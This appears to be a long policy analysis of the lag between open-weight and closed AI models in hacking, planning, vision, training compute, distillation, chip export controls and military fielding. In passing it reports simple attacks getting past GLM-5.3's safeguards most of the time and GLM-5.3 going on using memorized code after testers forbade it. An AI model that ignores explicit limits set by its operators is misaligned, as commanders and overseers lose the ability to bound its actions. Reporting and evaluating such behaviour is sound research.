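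GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released from November 2025 to February 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview improved most in multi-step attacks, where open-weight models were already weakest.

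After a jump like this, a lag measured on earlier models is a poor forecast of how long followers will take to catch up. If followers stayed exactly four months behind the old trend, they would need 4 + 7 = 11 months to match a model seven months ahead of that trend, or 7 to 17 months using Epoch AI's interval. Yet an analyst who measured the lag in July would still have found four months, because the best open-weight model had only just reached the level from before the jump. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

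Developers that trail the leaders can also improve suddenly. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October that the model had built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Three months earlier, K3 had failed to build any complete exploits for Chrome, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

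Epoch AI has a version of its capabilities index that covers only hacking. On October 16, Barry put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 had 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview had 165, and the two best closed models in October had 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

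Part of that lag built up after GLM-5.3's announcement. If we count from March or April to mid-August instead of mid-October, the lag is about four to five months, close to AISI's result for GLM-5.2 on short tasks.

The index also shows that Mythos Preview's lead lasted longer than four months. In mid-October, more than six months after Anthropic announced it, the best open-weight model was still five points behind. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. Both the score gap and this claim can be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work less reliably. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warning about open ones.

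Results from the security company Irregular support that reading. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Each attack had several dependent stages. Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs on the same benchmark, while GLM-5.3 could have completed at most 23%, because it never finished the other ten attacks. Closed models began to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of up to eight months on long attacks.

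| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None tested; below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
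| Lyptus Research, task length | GLM-5 | Not stated | 5.7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4–5 months at announcement, 6–7 in October |
| Irregular, multistage attacks | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 or later | Up to 8 months |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. By June, Epoch AI's cyber index included AISI's short tasks, The Last Ones, ExploitBench and Irregular's scenarios. A weakness these tests share, such as the lack of active defenders on AISI's networks, would affect several rows of the table.

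### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker must find a flaw and then exploit it, and most tests in Epoch AI's index measure exploitation. Evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Epoch AI cites the startup AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The lead maintainer of curl, which is heavily checked software, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools had. If both are right, open-weight models may trail by less at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

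The defense contractor Booz Allen (2026) found the opposite in its October index, where American models were clearly better at finding flaws in finished programs without seeing the source code. The best Chinese score for carrying out attacks rose from 47 to 70 in a single update, while the best American score was 86. Booz Allen does not give the lag in months.

Memorization may explain part of the disagreement. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot the changes. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. Memorization should help much less when a model cannot see the source code, as in Booz Allen's test and with most weapons systems and classified networks. Tests on well-known public software could therefore understate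 the lag on military targets.

GLM-5.3 also kept using memorized code after Irregular explicitly forbade it. For an armed force, this is a separate problem from capability, because a commander must be able to limit which systems an attack affects.

### Moonshot's decision to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro

The lag in hacking also depends on what developers choose to release. In October, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the company removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81%, while a version without these measures scored 90.5%. K3 had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot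 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

The drop from 90.5% to 81% cuts the odds of success by more than half, which would be about 140 points on CAISI's scale. At the pace American models have improved across all subjects, that is roughly two and a half months of progress. This estimate is rough because Moonshot's test is not one of CAISI's and hacking ability has recently improved unusually fast. Still, the filtering may have lengthened the lag by as much as many of the differences between analysts' methods change estimates of it.

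Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would advance the state of the art in cyber capability. It still has the stronger version, though, and could presumably give it to the Chinese government. A state that downloads the weaker published version could try to train the missing skills back in with its own data, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how hard that would be.

Z.ai accepted more risk than Moonshot did when it released GLM-5.3, the best open-weight hacking model in October. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. China's government may push other developers toward Moonshot's approach. In October it proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malicious software and on tools that find flaws automatically, InternetUA reports.

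The Decoder suggests that distillation is one reason for K3's weakness at hacking. If so, American developers may also be lengthening the lag. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trained on Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but very few of hacking. A leading developer could then slow the spread of a dangerous skill by blocking requests for it, while still selling access to the model's other abilities.

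### Intelligence, planning and images

Hacking is unusual among military skills because it is close to programming, which AI developers work harder to improve than almost anything else. A short lag in hacking is therefore weak evidence of a short lag in fields that matter mainly to armed forces. AISI says that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities.

The lags reported by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI do not cover intelligence analysis, military planning or the control of drones. The lag in these tasks would be hard to measure. Realistic questions are often secret, so a tester could put them to a closed model only on a secure network. The correct answer to an intelligence question also may not emerge for years.

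Office work is the nearest substitute for intelligence analysis. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, including short research reports and research on data centers. According to Mantell and Stewart, closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as data analysis, but fell short when they had to interpret results or decide what to investigate. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. This suggests that there is a sizable gap between open and closed models in the routine parts of an analyst's job, and that neither kind is reliable in the parts that need judgment. The test had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, so it does not give a lag in months.

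The same newsletter describes a test of planning based on the strategy video game Slay the Spire, in which a player makes a long series of decisions that depend on earlier ones. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Mantell and Stewart give no lag for open-weight models, but when an ability improves this fast, a follower six months behind may fail at something the leader does almost every time. A single-player card game doesn't test war planning well in two respects, because war also involves an opponent who adapts and information that may be false.

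On Epoch AI's test of visual and spatial reasoning, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. At that average pace, the best score rises about 36 percentage points in seven months. *RIP classic benchmarks* traces the test to a staff retreat where the Epoch AI team gave AI systems an assembly manual and asked at which step each piece was first needed. It also expresses the view that visual and spatial reasoning was generally behind reasoning about text.

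Seven months is longer than most estimates from public tests of text, but the 60 photographs are clear pictures of known objects and show only three pieces of furniture. Finding a camouflaged vehicle in a satellite image is a different problem, and specialized image-recognition programs may do it better than any chatbot. Seven months is a reasonable first guess at the lag for general models that have to reason about what they see, but it can't be used to estimate the lag for specialized programs.

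### Drones

Chatbot scores are least informative about drones that have to fly and find targets without a radio link. The onboard program has to react within a fraction of a second and run on a computer small and light enough for the drone to carry. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than the memory of a small drone's computer. Engineers use much smaller programs, trained on camera and flight data for a specific job.

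General ability can matter little for a job like three-dimensional furniture assembly. In a comparison on Wizwand's *Structural Furniture Assembly on IKEA*, a specialized model named AssemLM succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5.2 and 2.3% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. The closed general model led the open one by only 2.5 percentage points and trailed the specialized model by about 76, so an analyst who compared only the two general models would have learned almost nothing about who could do the task.

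Large language models can still help to direct drones from the ground, for example by dividing up an area or reassigning vehicles after losses. Anthropic has reported that China's armed forces used DeepSeek models for this kind of work, coordinating swarms of uncrewed vehicles. The open-weight lag may be a fair guide to that part of the system while the radio link works. Once an enemy jams the link, performance depends on the onboard program, its training data and the sensors. A country could match its rival in language models and still be years behind, or well ahead, in these other areas.

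## Training compute and how followers make up for having less

Open-weight developers look years behind when measured by training compute instead of test scores. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a third of the compute that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Yet K2.5 was far better than GPT-4 and scored close to GPT-5, which was then less than six months old. How long the lag stays short depends partly on how followers make up for having less compute, because some of their methods rely on American chips and models.

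### How analysts estimate training compute

For every token in its training data, a model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation* therefore uses a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Only active parameters count toward training compute, because most recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts. These models contain many separate parts, called experts, and only a few process each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

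Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025) lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for K2, for which the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4 Pro, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Closed developers rarely publish these numbers. Epoch AI estimates their models' training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice, usually 30–50%. If it doesn't know the hardware either, it can infer compute from benchmark scores, but those estimates can't be used to study how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

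Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by confidence. It expects, with 90% probability, that a "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | Epoch AI, likely |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | Formula (37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens) |
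| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | Epoch AI, likely |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | Epoch AI, likely |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 | Formula |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 10–20 | Formula, assuming 15.5 to 33 trillion tokens |

The compute estimates for closed models rest on weak evidence. GPT-4's comes from secondhand reports about OpenAI's hardware. Epoch AI grades it as likely in its data, but cites GPT-4 on its methods page as an example of a speculative estimate. By the central estimates, GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute as K2.5, but if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 90% range for that ratio runs from about 0.2 to about 700.

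Spending gives some independent support for a gap of this size. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Eleven times less compute, seven months behind

A follower can partly make up for a shortage of compute by waiting, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer with *k* times less compute than the leader would then need

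12 × ln *k* / ln 6 months

to reach the same capability. For a factor of 11, that is about 16 months. Even the longest lag that Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models from 2023 to 2025 was only 14 months.

K2.5 took less than half that time. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026 it had 148.2 ECI points, while GPT-5, released 173 days earlier, had 150. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, the missing 1.8 points are worth another month and a half, so K2.5 was about seven months behind GPT-5. Efficiency improves almost threefold in seven months, which leaves about a fourfold difference to explain. The unexplained part depends heavily on the true lag:

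| True lag | Efficiency gained by waiting | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 7 months | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
| 10 months | 4.5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 16 months | 11-fold | Nothing |

DeepSeek's R1 also followed a closed model closely, apparently with less training compute. It came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

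Part of the difference may come from overestimates of the compute used to train closed models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If the estimate for GPT-5 is also too high, and is double the true figure, the unexplained difference for K2.5 falls from fourfold to twofold.

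Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. On private tests the lag was eight to ten months, and a ten-month lag leaves a factor of only 2.6.

### Published methods, talent and cheap post-training

Chinese developers publish a lot about how they build their models, and they use each other's work. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (2026) traces K3's method of compressing its working memory to DeepSeek-V2, and says its way of spreading work evenly among the model's experts improves on DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of training compute as K2 did a year earlier.

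A 2.5-fold gain in a year is well short of sixfold, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. K3 also has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so Moonshot caught up partly by using more compute. Moonshot argues in its technical report that open-weight developers have relied too much on post-training, and that the gap to the best closed models will keep widening unless they also scale up pretraining.

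Followers can copy closed developers too, even without knowing the details of their methods. Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and within seven months a small academic team had built a similar program. It scored 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Several developers also produced reasoning models within months of o1's release.

But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute, because the leaders can copy too. OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers, while DeepSeek can't read theirs. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

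Copying should save followers more on research than on the final training run, since they can skip experiments that failed elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* makes a rough comparison possible, although the companies' figures cover different periods:

| Developer | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
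| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI outspent MiniMax about 15 to 1 on final training runs and about 40 to 1 on everything else. MiniMax may have needed so few experiments because others had already done them, but Epoch AI considers the evidence for this inconclusive. OpenAI outspent Z.ai by much closer ratios, 18 to 1 on final runs and 24 to 1 on everything else.

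The effect of talent is harder to measure. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits the skill and culture of Chinese teams, and the larger share of their compute that they can devote to training. Moonshot built K3 with roughly 300 employees. But OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Good engineers let Moonshot use new methods quickly, but they don't give it an advantage over companies that have at least as many good engineers.

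Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into one that solves problems, can take surprisingly little compute. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model that ranked with some of the best in the world, from DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI's compute figure for R1 is only about a fifth higher than the total for V3. Post-training has since grown. While training and testing K3, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual computers in which the model practices tasks. The formula leaves this work out, so it understates K3's compute, though it would understate a closed model's too.

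### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns from the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. These carry more information than the teacher's final answer because they also show how likely the alternatives were. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because its interface doesn't reveal enough of these probabilities.

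Followers can send a closed model a large number of prompts, save its answers and train their own model to produce the same text. This is what American companies and officials mean when they accuse Chinese developers of distillation. Distillation takes far less data than pretraining. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models, or about 4 billion tokens, which is roughly one eight-thousandth of V4 Pro's pretraining data.

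The student learns from worked solutions that the follower would otherwise have to buy from human experts or find by trial and error. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, says the company distills too because it is much cheaper than hiring people. The essay also argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the big gains come afterward from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes.

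Distillation also has a more direct military use because it can turn a large model into a smaller, cheaper one. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese research on this use.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused Chinese developers of distillation on February 12, 2026, in a letter to the House committee on competition with China. Anthropic made a similar accusation on February 23 against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 accounts, according to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026). MiniMax allegedly accounted for at least 10 million of those exchanges.

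Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account, a number a busy programmer could also reach. This helps explain why companies struggle to stop the practice. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

On April 23 a memorandum from the White House science office formally accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai portrays this cooperation as an effort to curb Chinese competitors.

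The accused companies say in their technical reports that they distilled from their own models. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained V4 to imitate all of them. Moonshot did the same for K3 with nine in-house teacher models, covering three kinds of work at three levels of reasoning effort. Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic's charge, since a company could use Claude's answers to begin training its specialists and not report it.

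By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had cut off Moonshot's access, and it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to a Reuters report summarized by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. If that is right, a follower that loses access to one company's models can switch to another's, as long as at least one company near the frontier still sells access.

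### How much distillation can explain

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that distillation probably lets a developer reach broad capabilities near the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

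The savings can be much larger on a single benchmark. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the resulting models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test.

The same experiment shows that the student's size limits how well distillation works. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%, not much better than the 25% it would get by guessing.

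A several-fold saving is about what K2.5 needs to make up for its smaller training compute. But this match is weak evidence, because the difference could also be explained by GPT-5 having used less compute than estimated or by the true lag being longer than measured, and nobody yet knows how much each contributes. Apart from measurement error, distillation is the only one of these explanations that clearly helps followers more than leaders.

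The White House memorandum said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. A model that only imitated its teacher would be unlikely to beat it, so any such case suggests that the follower's own reinforcement learning added to what the model learned from its teacher.

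Timing also limits distillation. A follower can't start until it has access to the teacher model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 only 64 days after Anthropic released it. That left Moonshot little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result, so it probably learned most of what it needed from older models or on its own. Followers can't distill a model that its developer keeps private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

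### Whether a shortage of chips will lengthen the lag

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a standard Nvidia training chip. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 had almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Horinger should reach 141,000 by early 2028, or 12% of Colossus 2's November 2026 capacity.

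Electricity is less of a problem for China than chips are. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a server of actual H100s needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. China has abundant energy and can supply the extra power.

Even 7% of Colossus 2 is a lot of compute for one training run. At 40% of top speed, 81,000 H100s would finish a run the size of K2.5's in about two days and one the size of GPT-5's in about 24 days. Chinese developers don't have enough chips to run hundreds of experiments, train the next model and serve their users all at once.

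Huawei can't fill the shortage soon either. Its output depends on how much high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor, it can get. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei, according to Epoch AI, and gets almost three times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a total lead of about 200 to 1. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 to 1 while Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 to 1, for a total of about 100 to 1. These ratios overstate the difference between American and Chinese AI developers because Nvidia's customers are spread around the world.

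Chinese developers increasingly run their models on Huawei chips. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training is more demanding than running a model because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without serious faults. Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China examines whether that is plausible in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

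Moonshot used Western chips. Tom's Hardware reported in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* that Moonshot's disclosures about K3 point to Nvidia chips made for export and to a second, unnamed supplier. The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development. Chinese companies could legally rent such chips without importing them.

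The US Commerce Department moved to close this route in November 2026. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which summarizes reports by Reuters and The Information, describes the new rule. Anyone who ships American chips to a data center abroad needs a license if the site provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. A training run the size of K2.5's would take seven and a half months on 750 H100s. A developer might try to combine several sites below the limit, but training works badly when the chips are far apart.

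Insiders told the two outlets that the new restrictions could soon delay model releases. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. It now aims for the end of the year, and the restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, the time between its flagship models could grow from six months to twelve or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Both companies may have reasons to blame American rules for delays with other causes, so the reports are only early evidence.

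A delay like that would soon lengthen the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a level that closed models reached on September 1, 2026. If nobody published a better open-weight model before July 2027, the lag would be ten months by then. But DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and the American open-weight developers would all have to go eight months without beating K3.1 Pro.

### Faster research at the frontier

The lag could also grow even if the compute ratio stays the same, if leaders start improving their methods faster than followers do. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

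Suppose the leaders' efficiency now improves tenfold a year while the followers' still improves sixfold. Each year the followers would fall behind by another factor of 1.7, which would take them more than three months to make up at their own pace. The lag would grow by that much every year even if the supply of chips stayed the same.

AI itself could cause such a split. A leading developer has the best models first and the chips to run many copies of them as researchers. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the benefit of doing this was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Kaplan wrote that recent gains in capability had come mainly from algorithmic progress, but that compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If better methods come from experiments and experiments need chips, a developer with ten times the compute should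 also find better methods sooner.

Followers can automate their research too. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. CNAS worries that distillation would let Chinese developers keep the gains from each American generation just as automated research accelerates. So far the published lag shows no sign of a split between leaders and followers, since K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind in November, well after OpenAI's acceleration began. But the published lag would not reveal a split between unreleased models.

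### Whether export controls can lengthen it

Supporters of export controls argue that chips are the one input China can't replace quickly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold. Selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

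Opponents of tighter chip controls point to Moonshot's Kimi K3. A week before its release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, saying that the whole Western strategy rests on the assumption that computing power determines capability. Opponents argue that the shortage forced Moonshot to become more efficient. Axios also reports that Chinese companies obtained restricted Nvidia chips anyway. Tighter controls also give developers more reason to put up with Huawei's chips and help improve them.

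K3 is weaker evidence against export controls than it first appears. If Moonshot depended on Nvidia chips abroad, its success shows that the controls had a large gap, but is little evidence of what would happen once the gap closes. K3 also took more compute than its predecessors. K2.5 is stronger evidence against the controls because it came within about seven months of GPT-5 with roughly a ninth to a twelfth of the compute, if the central estimates are anywhere near right.

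The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what controls could achieve. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, halving a follower's compute should set it back about four and a half months. K2.5's elevenfold compute deficit set it back only seven months, which implies a delay of about two months per halving. By these estimates, extending a six-month lag to 12 months, the lower end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, would require cutting Chinese developers' compute, relative to American developers', to between two-fifths and one-eighth of its present level. The cut could be smaller if distillation were also reduced.

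A cut of that size is conceivable if the new rule on rented chips works and smuggling stays small, but it would take time to have an effect. Chinese developers keep the chips they already own, and the models they release in early 2027 will mostly come from compute used in 2026. By 2028, Huawei should have much more memory for its chips. Controls therefore have the best chance of lengthening the lag in the period from about mid-2027 until Huawei can supply a larger share of what Chinese developers need.

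## How long armed forces take to put a model into use

A better model gives an armed force no advantage until its people can use it in their work. This delay, the fielding time, affects the leader's advantage as follows:

lead in service = lead in models + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

Suppose the leader gets a model six months before its rival. If the leader then spends 12 months approving and installing it and the rival spends six, both start using it on the same day. If the leader needs only three months and the rival needs 12, the six-month lead grows to 15 months.

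A rival that fields models faster than the leader can shorten the lead by at most the leader's own fielding time, because the rival's fielding time cannot fall below zero. A leader that is six months ahead in models and fields each one within a month stays at least five months ahead in service. Whether a rival could overtake the United States by fielding models faster therefore depends first on how long the United States takes to field its own.

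### American fielding times

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had installed the model in an offline cloud for top secret work, though officials could only test it at that point (DefenseScoop, *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024). Microsoft had spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa (McKay, *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*).

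The US government approved Microsoft's OpenAI service for top secret work on January 16, 2025, 22 months after GPT-4 came out. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* reports that the service by then offered GPT-4o, which was eight months old. Approval for the Pentagon's secret-level data followed in early February, according to Microsoft (2025).

Microsoft offered GPT-5.2 in its secret and top secret clouds on January 15, 2026, only about five weeks after OpenAI released the model in December 2025, according to *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026). Microsoft attributes the faster timetable to demand from government customers, but it also had an approved platform ready, which it had lacked for GPT-4.

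New systems still take much longer. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its main portal for AI tools, on December 9, 2025, with only Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would follow. In June an OpenAI official expected it in early July, but it went live on August 31, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former defense official called the preparation "arduous." The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could break in or the model could get out.

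| Model or product | Counting from | Available on | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Public release, March 2023 | Top secret cloud, for testing only, May 2024 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o | Public release, May 2024 | Top secret cloud, January 2025 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | Public release, December 2025 | Secret and top secret clouds, January 2026 | 5 weeks |
| Grok | Agreement, about December 2025 | GenAI.mil, unclassified work, August 2026 | About 8 months |
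| ChatGPT Mil | Announcement, February 2026 | GenAI.mil, unclassified work, August 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| GPT-5.6 | Public release, July 2026 | Unclassified government cloud, early August 2026 | About 4 weeks |

The GPT-5.6 dates come from *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) and *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). Although that cloud is not a military network, the episode fits the same pattern, in which a new model reaches an already approved service within weeks, while a new service takes most of a year.

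The Pentagon wants the shorter time to become normal. In a January 2026 memorandum, it told its AI office to ensure that vendors can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion," according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The office must also report monthly on how fast it deploys AI, and officials who refuse to share data have seven days to justify the refusal, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). GPT-5.2, released before the memorandum, would have missed the target by about five days.

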